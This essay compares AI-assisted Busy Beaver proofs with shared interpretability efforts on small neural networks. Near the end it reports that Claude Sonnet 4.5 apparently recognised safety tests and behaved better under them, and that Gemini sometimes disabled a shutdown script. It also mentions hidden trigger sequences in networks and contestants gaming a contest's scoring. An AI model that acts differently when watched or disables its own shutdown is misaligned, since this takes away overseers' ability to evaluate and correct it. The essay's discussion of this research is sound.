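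### Translating the five-state proof

In July 2026, Marcelo Fornet used Claude to translate the S(5) proof from Coq into Lean. The first version, which BusyBeaverWiki dates to 14 July, lacked only the proofs for the two hardest machines, Skelet #1 and Skelet #17. The proof for Skelet #17 followed on 16 July, and the proof for Skelet #1 completed the translation on 25 July.

The translation makes it much less likely that an undetected software bug undermines the result, because Coq and Lean are separate programs and a false proof would now have to pass both. An independent proof would be stronger evidence, since the two versions follow the same argument and could share a mistake in the definitions.

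### A new Busy Beaver value

AI systems have also helped to prove new results. In the Beeping Busy Beaver problem, a machine quasihalts when it uses one of its states for the last time, even if it runs forever. BBB(n) is the latest step at which any n-state, two-symbol machine quasihalts when started on a blank tape.

Nick Drozd found the four-state champion in July 2021:

| State | Reading 0 | Reading 1 |
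|---|---|---|
| A | 1RB | 1LC |
| B | 1RD | 1RB |
| C | 0RD | 0RC |
| D | 1LD | 1LA |

After 32,779,478 steps, this machine begins to move left over blank cells in state D. It writes a 1 on each one and stays in D, so it never returns to A, B or C. By comparison, four-state machines that halt run for at most 107 steps.

A contributor called carrino started working with Claude in July 2026 to prove that no other four-state machine quasihalts later. BusyBeaverWiki reports that carrino settled the last 290 machines in the Coq proof on 2 August, establishing that BBB(4) = 32,779,478. The five-state proof had taken a large collaboration two years. The two problems differ in difficulty, and carrino could build on earlier deciders and Coq code, but one volunteer with an AI system still finished a problem of this type strikingly quickly.

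### Deciders written by AI

Fractran has its own Busy Beaver problem, which asks how long a halting program of a given size can run. In March 2026, Yuen used Claude Opus 4.6 to prove that the last 140 unsolved programs of size 21 never halt. This gave a value of 31,957,632 steps, which BusyBeaverWiki described as tentative. Claude also found a program of size 22, and deciding whether it halts looks like a hard mathematical problem.

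Settling programs one at a time becomes impractical as their number grows. For size 23, the contributor @-d had Claude Opus 4.8 write two deciders, which potentially reduced the number of holdouts from 21,233 to 694. @-d then settled another 602 individually. After further work with Claude, 13 were left, and 12 of these behave like random walks, as Antihydra does.

These AI-written deciders can have bugs like any others, so the project faces the same question of trust as in 2022. BusyBeaverWiki therefore lists 231,432 holdouts for size 24, or 10,838 if one accepts the results of AI-created deciders. Formal proofs that the deciders are correct, like the ones in the five-state proof, would remove the need for two counts.

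### Smaller machines for famous theories

Contributors have also used AI to shrink the machines tied to the consistency of set theory. The smallest such machine for ZF in the paper on S(5) has 432 states. In September 2026, a user posting as @_Mira___Mira_ claimed to have used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to build a 387-state machine whose halting is independent of ZFC, and by the end of the month had reduced it to 256 states. A formal proof was still in progress.

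On 16 November, another contributor used GPT-6 Astra to find a 192-state machine that halts only if New Foundations, an alternative set theory, is inconsistent. According to the bulletin that theHigherGeometer quotes, GPT-6 Astra found an informal argument that a variant of the theory is as strong as New Foundations, which was a new result, and Claude Fable 5.2 then turned the argument into a Lean proof.

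If the constructions are right, these machines lower the number of states at which some Busy Beaver values become unprovable in a given theory. They don't help find the value of S(6).

### Counting the six-state holdouts

The list of six-state machines, reduced in the same way as the five-state list, has about 33 billion entries. The table below shows how many remained unsolved on the lists that mxdys and others used during 2026. The April figure comes from BusyBeaverWiki's *BB6 holdouts 1119.txt* (2026), the October figure from BusyBeaverWiki's main page on the six-state problem, and the rest from the monthly bulletins.

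| Date | Holdouts | Settled since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 1,326 | |
| End of January | 1,314 | 12 |
| End of February | 1,214 | 100 |
| End of March | 1,161 | 53 |
| Late April | 1,119 | 42 |
| End of June | 1,094 | 25 |
| 28 July | 1,064 | 30 |
| 31 August | 999 | 65 |
| 30 September | 797 | 202 |
| 30 October | 608 | 189 |

The count for 30 October treats equivalent machines as one, because an answer for one also gives the answer for the others. Counted separately, 1,303 machines were left on that date. Comparing the 1,303 with the 1,326 at the end of 2025 would mix the two methods, and could give the false impression that almost nothing had happened in ten months.

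The number of unsolved machines also depends on what qualifies as a solution. An informal count leaves out any machine for which someone has given a convincing argument, while a stricter count includes every machine that lacks a Coq proof. According to BusyBeaverWiki, at the end of March the informal count was 1,159, mxdys's list had 1,161 machines, and 1,187 machines lacked a Coq proof. These gaps are small because contributors usually formalise new results within a few months.

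### How much of the recent progress is due to AI

Contributors settled 391 machines in September and October 2026, more than in the previous eight months combined. According to BusyBeaverWiki, the increasing use of AI solvers was a large factor in September's rise. Its main page on the problem says AI has helped with a substantial portion of the six-state holdouts, especially the last thousand.

Nobody has published the exact share of the work done by AI systems. The best breakdown is for August, when mxdys reported that a language model had produced proofs for 20 machines. By then, mxdys had confirmed two of these and was still reviewing the rest. The model had also written 32 other Coq proofs and helped find settings for existing deciders that settled ten more machines. Some of this work may have appeared on later lists, so we can't calculate the model's share by dividing these numbers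 by the 65 machines settled that month.

Of the 20 proofs, 16 were for a family of machines called Counter Class 1, and mxdys had settled all 16 machines by 4 September. This suggests that the unreviewed proofs were mostly sound, or at least easy to repair.

People have continued to find solutions by other means. In February, before the increase, a contributor called prurq developed a faster way to simulate certain machines and found one that halts after 30,505,241,149,212 steps. Another, Alistaire, simulated 13 machines for more than ten trillion steps. Because prurq had already simulated six of them, the overlap served as an independent check. In August, prurq found four more machines that halt.

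The fall in the count also overstates how many new ideas people or AI systems have had. The list of 24 September had 40 fewer machines than the previous one. At least 31 of the 40 removed machines were counters that behave alike, so a single approach could probably deal with most of them. The count can therefore drop suddenly when somebody understands a family of similar machines, and then stay almost level for months.

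Progress was rapid even before AI solvers became common. During 2025, the count fell 63%, from 3,571 to 1,326. Much of BusyBeaverWiki's discussion of new methods covers an improved decider by mxdys that searches for finite automata. In the first ten months of 2026, the count fell 54%, but all the earlier methods had failed on the machines left that year, and these machines were probably harder on average.

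The results since February support Myers's guess that the holdouts vary widely in difficulty. Half of the 1,214 machines left at the end of that month had been settled by 30 October, after years of earlier work had failed to settle them. The remaining half includes Antihydra and other Cryptids, which may need new mathematics. It may also include a machine that halts after more steps than the current champion, which better simulators might fail to detect. For these reasons, Blanchard and colleagues predict that nobody will ever prove the value of S(6), in what they call a "long standing tradition of hope" about Busy Beaver values.

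## Shared attempts to interpret networks and what the Turing machine record suggests for them

Public projects about small neural networks have also attracted volunteers, but none has produced a settled list like the one for five-state machines. Part of the reason may be what the organisers asked people to find out and how answers could be checked.

### Fifty thousand networks and no question

MLC@Home used volunteers' computers to train small recurrent networks for researchers to study. Its first dataset has 10,000 networks for each of five simple machines, including one that keeps track of parity. All 50,000 networks have 4,364 parameters and differ only in their weights. A second dataset uses the same machines, except that one particular series of three commands inverts the next three outputs. For a third, the project trained networks with 136,846 parameters to imitate 100 randomly generated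 automata.

The project completed these three datasets but didn't pose a problem for people to solve about each network. It suggested comparing the first two datasets to see how similar networks behave after slightly different training. The same pair could also be used to ask whether a given network responds to a secret series of commands. Anyone could confirm a "yes" by entering the three commands and watching the outputs flip, but a certain "no" would require ruling out every possible trigger in every context, much as proving that a Turing machine never halts requires ruling out a halt at every future step.

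### Casper's two challenges

In February 2023 Stephen Casper, a researcher at MIT, released two trained networks and asked people to work out the rule used to label their training data. The participants had not chosen the networks or the tasks. Casper's *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges* explains that interpretability researchers usually do choose the models and tasks they study, which makes their methods look better than they are.

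The first network classified images of handwritten digits. The secret rule added up the differences in brightness between an image and one particular picture. The label was 1 if the total was small or large, and 0 if it was in between. In *Solving the mechanistic interpretability challenges*, Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn report that the network had developed detectors and "anti-detectors" for the picture, and answered 1 when either kind responded. Casper had published the picture as a hint, which allowed another person to find the rule just by playing with the network.

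The second network was a one-layer transformer that classified pairs of whole numbers, x and y, into two classes. Its rule was much stranger. One step rounds x^1.5 down, divides by 8, subtracts 5 from the remainder, and adds the result to a running total that decides the label. When y is 100, the total is 5 for x = 10, which gives the label 1, and −1 for x = 12, which gives the label 0.

Heimersheim and Hobbhahn worked out how this network chooses its labels, but they did not recover the rule. In *Solving the mechanistic interpretability challenges* they argue that nobody could feasibly recover it from the weights, because the network never learned it. Nearly all the processing happens in the embedding, which can store a suitable entry for each x without computing x^1.5. Casper accepted the solution "with an asterisk".

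Several others who tried the challenges got stuck. Casper took the second result as evidence that networks often interpolate between examples instead of learning a simple algorithm. One network trained on a deliberately odd rule is weak evidence for that, but the result does show a problem with asking what rule produced a network's training labels. The network may not contain the answer, whereas a Turing machine always either halts or doesn't.

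### A puzzle network that nobody trained

The trading firm Jane Street published a network with about 2,500 layers of weights. The weights are all whole numbers that someone deliberately chose. The network takes a piece of text and outputs 0 for almost every input. The firm asked people to figure out what the network does, and later described how a student named Alex solved it.

Alex started at the end. For each of 16 whole numbers v, the last two layers compute

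ReLU(v − x − 1) − 2 ReLU(v − x) + ReLU(v − x + 1)

where x is a fixed target. This is 1 if v = x and 0 for every other whole number. The network then adds the 16 results and subtracts 15, so its output is above 0 only if all 16 numbers match their targets.

Alex tried to find a text that produced the right numbers by solving the whole network as a system of constraints. Merging neurons that only passed a value along cut the problem from about 2 million nodes to 75,000, but the solver still didn't finish. A different type of solver reduced a later version to 20,000 variables and then stalled.

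Alex then noticed that the layer widths repeated 32 times, and guessed that the network computed a hash function, which scrambles a text into a number and is hard to reverse. Comparing the network's internal values with several common hash functions showed that the function was MD5. Even then, the only practical way to find the text was to try pairs of English words until one matched.

So Alex had a short and nearly complete description of the mechanism but couldn't tell from it which input would produce a 1. Similarly, we can't tell from Antihydra's short rules whether it halts. Alex's description was also slightly wrong for long texts, because a bug that Jane Street hadn't known about makes the network's output differ from MD5 when the input has more than 32 characters. Tests on short texts alone would never have revealed this.

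The puzzle did have an answer that was easy to check, since anyone could enter the two words and look at the output. Bau Lab's *Mech Interp Puzzles* are closer to ordinary interpretability. The lab releases small trained networks, usually one a month, that do tasks such as counting the distinct symbols in a sequence of ten, and asks people to work out the algorithm each one uses.

### Open challenges from ARC

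The AlgZoo challenge is to produce an estimate of the 432-parameter network's accuracy that competes with random sampling, rather than a description. ARC also supplies five networks of the same design, trained from different random starting points. A good method should work on these too, which makes it harder to succeed with an explanation that fits only one network. The partial analyses that readers posted did not meet the challenge.

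ARC's contest on random networks drew far more entries, with prizes of $50,000 in its first main phase and $100,000 in its second. Each entry was a program that received a network's weights and estimated the average output of every neuron in the last layer. AIcrowd, which ran the contest, scored each program by multiplying its squared error by the share of the computing budget it used, counting any share below a half as a half.

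Keeping the scoring fair took a lot of policing. The Alignment Research Center warned contestants at the start that people could hack the software that counted their arithmetic. In *Phase 1 final evaluation question*, a participant pointed out that one entry used exactly the same amount of arithmetic on all the hidden test networks but varying amounts on the public ones, and suspected that someone had fitted it to the public ones. At the end of the phase, two entries disappeared from the top of the table. Their errors were lower than any published technique could explain, and jamesrahenry notes that the organisers removed them without explaining how they had worked. For the second phase, AIcrowd banned all computation outside the counting software.

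The Busy Beaver Challenge didn't have to track how much computing went into finding mxdys's proof, because the amount didn't matter. A contest that asks for a good estimate made with little computing must measure how much contestants use, which gives them a reason to hide some of it.

Prizes also discouraged people from sharing. One participant found that 864 of 1,405 graded entries scored better than their own, and nearly all of those 864 had no public description. As jamesrahenry puts it, "score prizes reward silence". ARC had anticipated some of this and offered separate prizes for the method that most improved its understanding. ARC's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* says ARC is less interested in heavy sampling, finely tuned constants and opaque code optimised by language models.

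Some contestants built on one another's work. The entry with the lowest error of any published method combined one team's way of skipping unnecessary neurons with a choice of test inputs that several other teams had developed. Another contestant, trim_qewas, found a way to rule out many ideas at once by replacing one quantity inside an estimator with its true value and measuring how much the final estimate improved. No method that only improves the estimate of that quantity can do better. By jamesrahenry's account, trim_qewas eliminated 54 families of methods this way, using about 15 minutes of computing for each. Even a method with perfect knowledge of the averages and correlations in every layer would have placed only about fifth.

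### AI agents as interpreters

AI agents can now do some of this work. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) tested four language models on 84 small transformers whose workings were already known. Other researchers had made these transformers by compiling short programs into weights, then retraining the weights to look more natural while keeping each component's job the same. One program, for example, computes the fraction of letters so far that are x, so the input c, x, a gives 0, 1/2, 1/3. One component marks each x and another averages the marks.

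The agents received the relevant components and five input-output examples. They had to put each component into one of five categories, describe what it did, and state the overall task. The system required them to observe a component, propose a role for it, and test the proposal by writing code that changed the component's activity.

| Model | Task described correctly | Component category correct | Code ran without errors |
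|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83% | 76% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75% | 79% | 93% |
| GPT-5.4 | 63% | 74% | 52% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 25% | 67% | 62% |

The category scores are less impressive than they look because 72 of the 163 components belong to one category, so an agent that always chose it would be right 44% of the time. The agents did worse at describing the components in words, where the best average score was 0.59 out of 1.

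A correct task description also doesn't show that an agent understood the network. Khan and colleagues let Claude Code, a general coding agent, work on 31 of the tasks in its own way. It described the task correctly as often as their system did with the same model. But it tested the network by intervening on it in only 15 cases, and in four it never loaded the network and inferred the task from the examples.

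A final test used ten components of Llama-3-8B, an ordinary language model, as it added three numbers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 described eight of them correctly. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had been best at describing the small tasks, got one right and seven wrong. Newer models have since replaced all of these, so the success rates are probably out of date, but it is likely to remain difficult for longer to tell a tested explanation from a plausible guess.

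### Five conditions that helped the Busy Beaver Challenge

The Busy Beaver Challenge had five advantages that we can look for in interpretability projects. Nobody appears to have published this comparison, so it is an inference from the records of both.

| Condition | Five-state Turing machines | Small trained networks |
|---|---|---|
| A complete list | 181,385,789 machines stand for all the rest | Fixed collections exist, but none is exhaustive |
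| A yes-or-no result for each | The machine halts or it doesn't | Rare, though a threshold could create one |
| A cheap check that needs no trust | Coq checks the proof | Compact proofs come close |
| A visible count of what remains | The website showed it | Easy to add, but apparently missing |
| Tools that settle many cases at once | The loop decider settled 96.7% of the list | Only for particular tasks or narrow questions |

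Interpretability researchers already have fixed lists of networks. A project could fix the task, the network's design, the training procedure and the random starting points, as MLC@Home largely did, and its list would then be complete for that procedure. It could not list every possible network, since even ten 32-bit weights have 2^320 possible settings. A list that is complete for one procedure is probably enough, because nobody needs to rule out a record-breaking network the way the Busy Beaver Challenge had to rule out a longer-running machine.

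Platforms that collect explanations of large models are further from having a complete list of what there is to explain. Neuronpedia is an open site for sharing features and circuits. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) cites it as a reference and a set of tools. A feature is a pattern of activity that seems to stand for something, such as a topic or a name. Researchers often find features with sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activity into many separate parts. Larger autoencoders keep producing features that smaller ones missed, so there is no agreed total to measure progress against.

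A yes-or-no result is harder to arrange. A good question is whether someone can prove that the network is at least 95% accurate with a proof below some maximum length. Without the proof requirement, random sampling would answer the question almost immediately. Finding such a proof would settle the question, and the proof would serve as a certificate. Gross and colleagues' compact proofs already work roughly like this, apart from the gap between exact and rounded arithmetic. ARC's estimates are harder to use this way because nobody has to prove them and their value depends on how much computation they use.

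For a question like this, anyone could keep a public count of the networks that still lack a short enough proof. The count might never reach zero, because some accurate networks may have no short proof. Even Wu and colleagues' proofs guaranteed nothing for about half of their S5 networks.

We can be least confident of finding **tools that settle many cases** for networks. Two simple deciders settled nearly all the five-state Turing machines. Some automated methods exist for networks: MIPS succeeded on about half of its tasks, and verifiers can answer narrow questions about a range of inputs. But the explanations that support the best accuracy proofs each apply to one task. Knowing how a network adds on a circle doesn't help prove that another network can find the second-largest number. ARC is betting that a general method exists, but so far it has one mainly for wide, shallow networks with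 random weights.

### Proofs without insight

A project built around certificates might collect thousands of valid proofs that teach nobody anything. The Turing machine work has many such proofs, and ARC's contest rewarded clever sampling although it was meant to encourage the opposite. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which sets out the new approach of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, gives another example of this danger. A lie detector that catches only explicit admissions such as "I should lie now" would do very well on a benchmark full of them but would miss real strategic deception.

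Limiting the length of a proof reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. However, the dull proofs in the Busy Beaver Challenge were useful because they settled nearly all the machines and left a short list of hard ones. People discovered the Fibonacci counters in Skelet #10 and the Gray code in Skelet #17 because no decider could settle those machines. An automatic method that proved accuracy bounds for most of a collection of networks could likewise show researchers which ones deserve a closer look, even if its proofs explained very little.

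### Networks too small to matter

A second worry is that tiny networks may teach us little about large ones. Google DeepMind's team leaves toy models off its list of reliably useful settings to study because it thinks researchers can easily end up studying quirks that don't generalise. Casper blames toy problems and hand-picked tasks for much of interpretability's lack of practical success. One reader replied that toy problems need few resources, are open to more people, and are good for testing immature ideas, and that researchers can always discard solutions that don't scale.

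ARC argues that because language models can easily do the tasks in AlgZoo, anyone who wants to understand a language model fully should first be able to understand a network that does only one of those tasks. ARC expects that explaining networks with a few hundred parameters will have to become "pretty easy" before full explanations of the largest models are possible. This is a good argument that success on small networks is necessary, but it doesn't show that the methods would scale. It also applies only to people who aim to understand language models fully.

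Improved versions of the five-state Busy Beaver methods, together with newer ones, have settled nearly all the six-state machines, so most of the knowledge carried over. But the six-state machines also include Cryptids, which nobody had encountered among the five-state machines. Going from a network with 432 parameters to one with billions is a far bigger jump than going from five states to six.

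### Whether to aim at full explanation

Interpretability researchers disagree about whether complete explanations are worth pursuing. In late 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced that it had given up complete reverse-engineering as its main goal. The team's leader, Neel Nanda, had led the work on modular addition, one of the best-known complete explanations of a network. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) recommends choosing tasks that can be tested on today's models and that bear on the safety of future ones.

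The team's main reason is disappointment with the progress of ambitious work, including its own. It spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and measured success by how closely they reproduced a network's activity. The researchers now think they learned little from this measure, because they didn't know how much a somewhat smaller error mattered. They learned more from practical tests, in which the autoencoders often did worse than simpler methods. Networks can also compensate when someone removes a component, which makes experiments on them hard to interpret.

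They also argue that partial understanding is often enough. When Anthropic tested its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, the rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0%, apparently because the model had become good at recognising tests. Using just one pair of contrasting prompts, Anthropic's researchers found a direction in the model's activity associated with that recognition. When they subtracted it, the rate rose to about 8%. This repaired the safety test, even though they had only a very incomplete picture of the model's internals. DeepMind's researchers investigated why Gemini sometimes disabled a script that would shut it down. Its written reasoning suggested that it was confused about which instruction took priority, and it always complied once the researchers clarified this.

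A member of OpenAI's interpretability team, writing in a personal capacity, defended the older goal a few days later in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. The post compares full understanding to using a debugger, which can reveal several wrong assumptions at once, and practical experiments to printing a few values and guessing. It adds that people who know why a safety method works are more likely to predict when it will stop working, which matters if future systems are very different from current ones.

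The post also argues that ambitious work has clear measures of progress. Researchers can replace part of a network with their explanation of it and see how much worse the network performs. Every current technique scores zero on the strictest measures of this kind, so there is plenty of room for improvement. As a sign of progress, the post cites circuits made of about half a dozen neurons and attention channels. A well-known 2022 analysis needed more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, for behaviour of similar complexity. But the smaller circuits come from new networks that OpenAI trained to be easier to interpret, so the comparison isn't quite fair.

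One commenter doubted that the goal makes sense. Being sure of an answer about a network, the commenter argued, requires showing that no hidden structure anywhere in it could overturn that answer, and large models contain too much detail for this. If the goal is only a good heuristic argument, the commenter saw little difference between it and pragmatic work. Critics of pragmatic work worry that practical scores will crowd out understanding. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, by yogesh, argues that researchers can't really pursue both because they will always end up favoring the score.

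ARC doesn't fully fit either side. It aims to exploit all the structure in a network, which is as ambitious as any goal in the field, but it doesn't require that people understand the result. In a progress update, ARC (2025) credits its fastest progress in years mostly to adopting the measurable target of outperforming random sampling. That is close to DeepMind's advice to test ideas against concrete tasks, although the two organisations chose very different tasks.

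Much of the disagreement is about the parts of a network that have no simple explanation. DeepMind's researchers think networks have some clear structure, which explains the main features of their behaviour, and a long tail of messy rules of thumb. They are willing to ignore these rules or to put limits on their effects. That seems right for many purposes, just as the deciders could ignore most of what a Turing machine was doing. It is riskier when the concern is a rare failure, which may depend on something that has never yet been triggered, like Antihydra's rule for halting.
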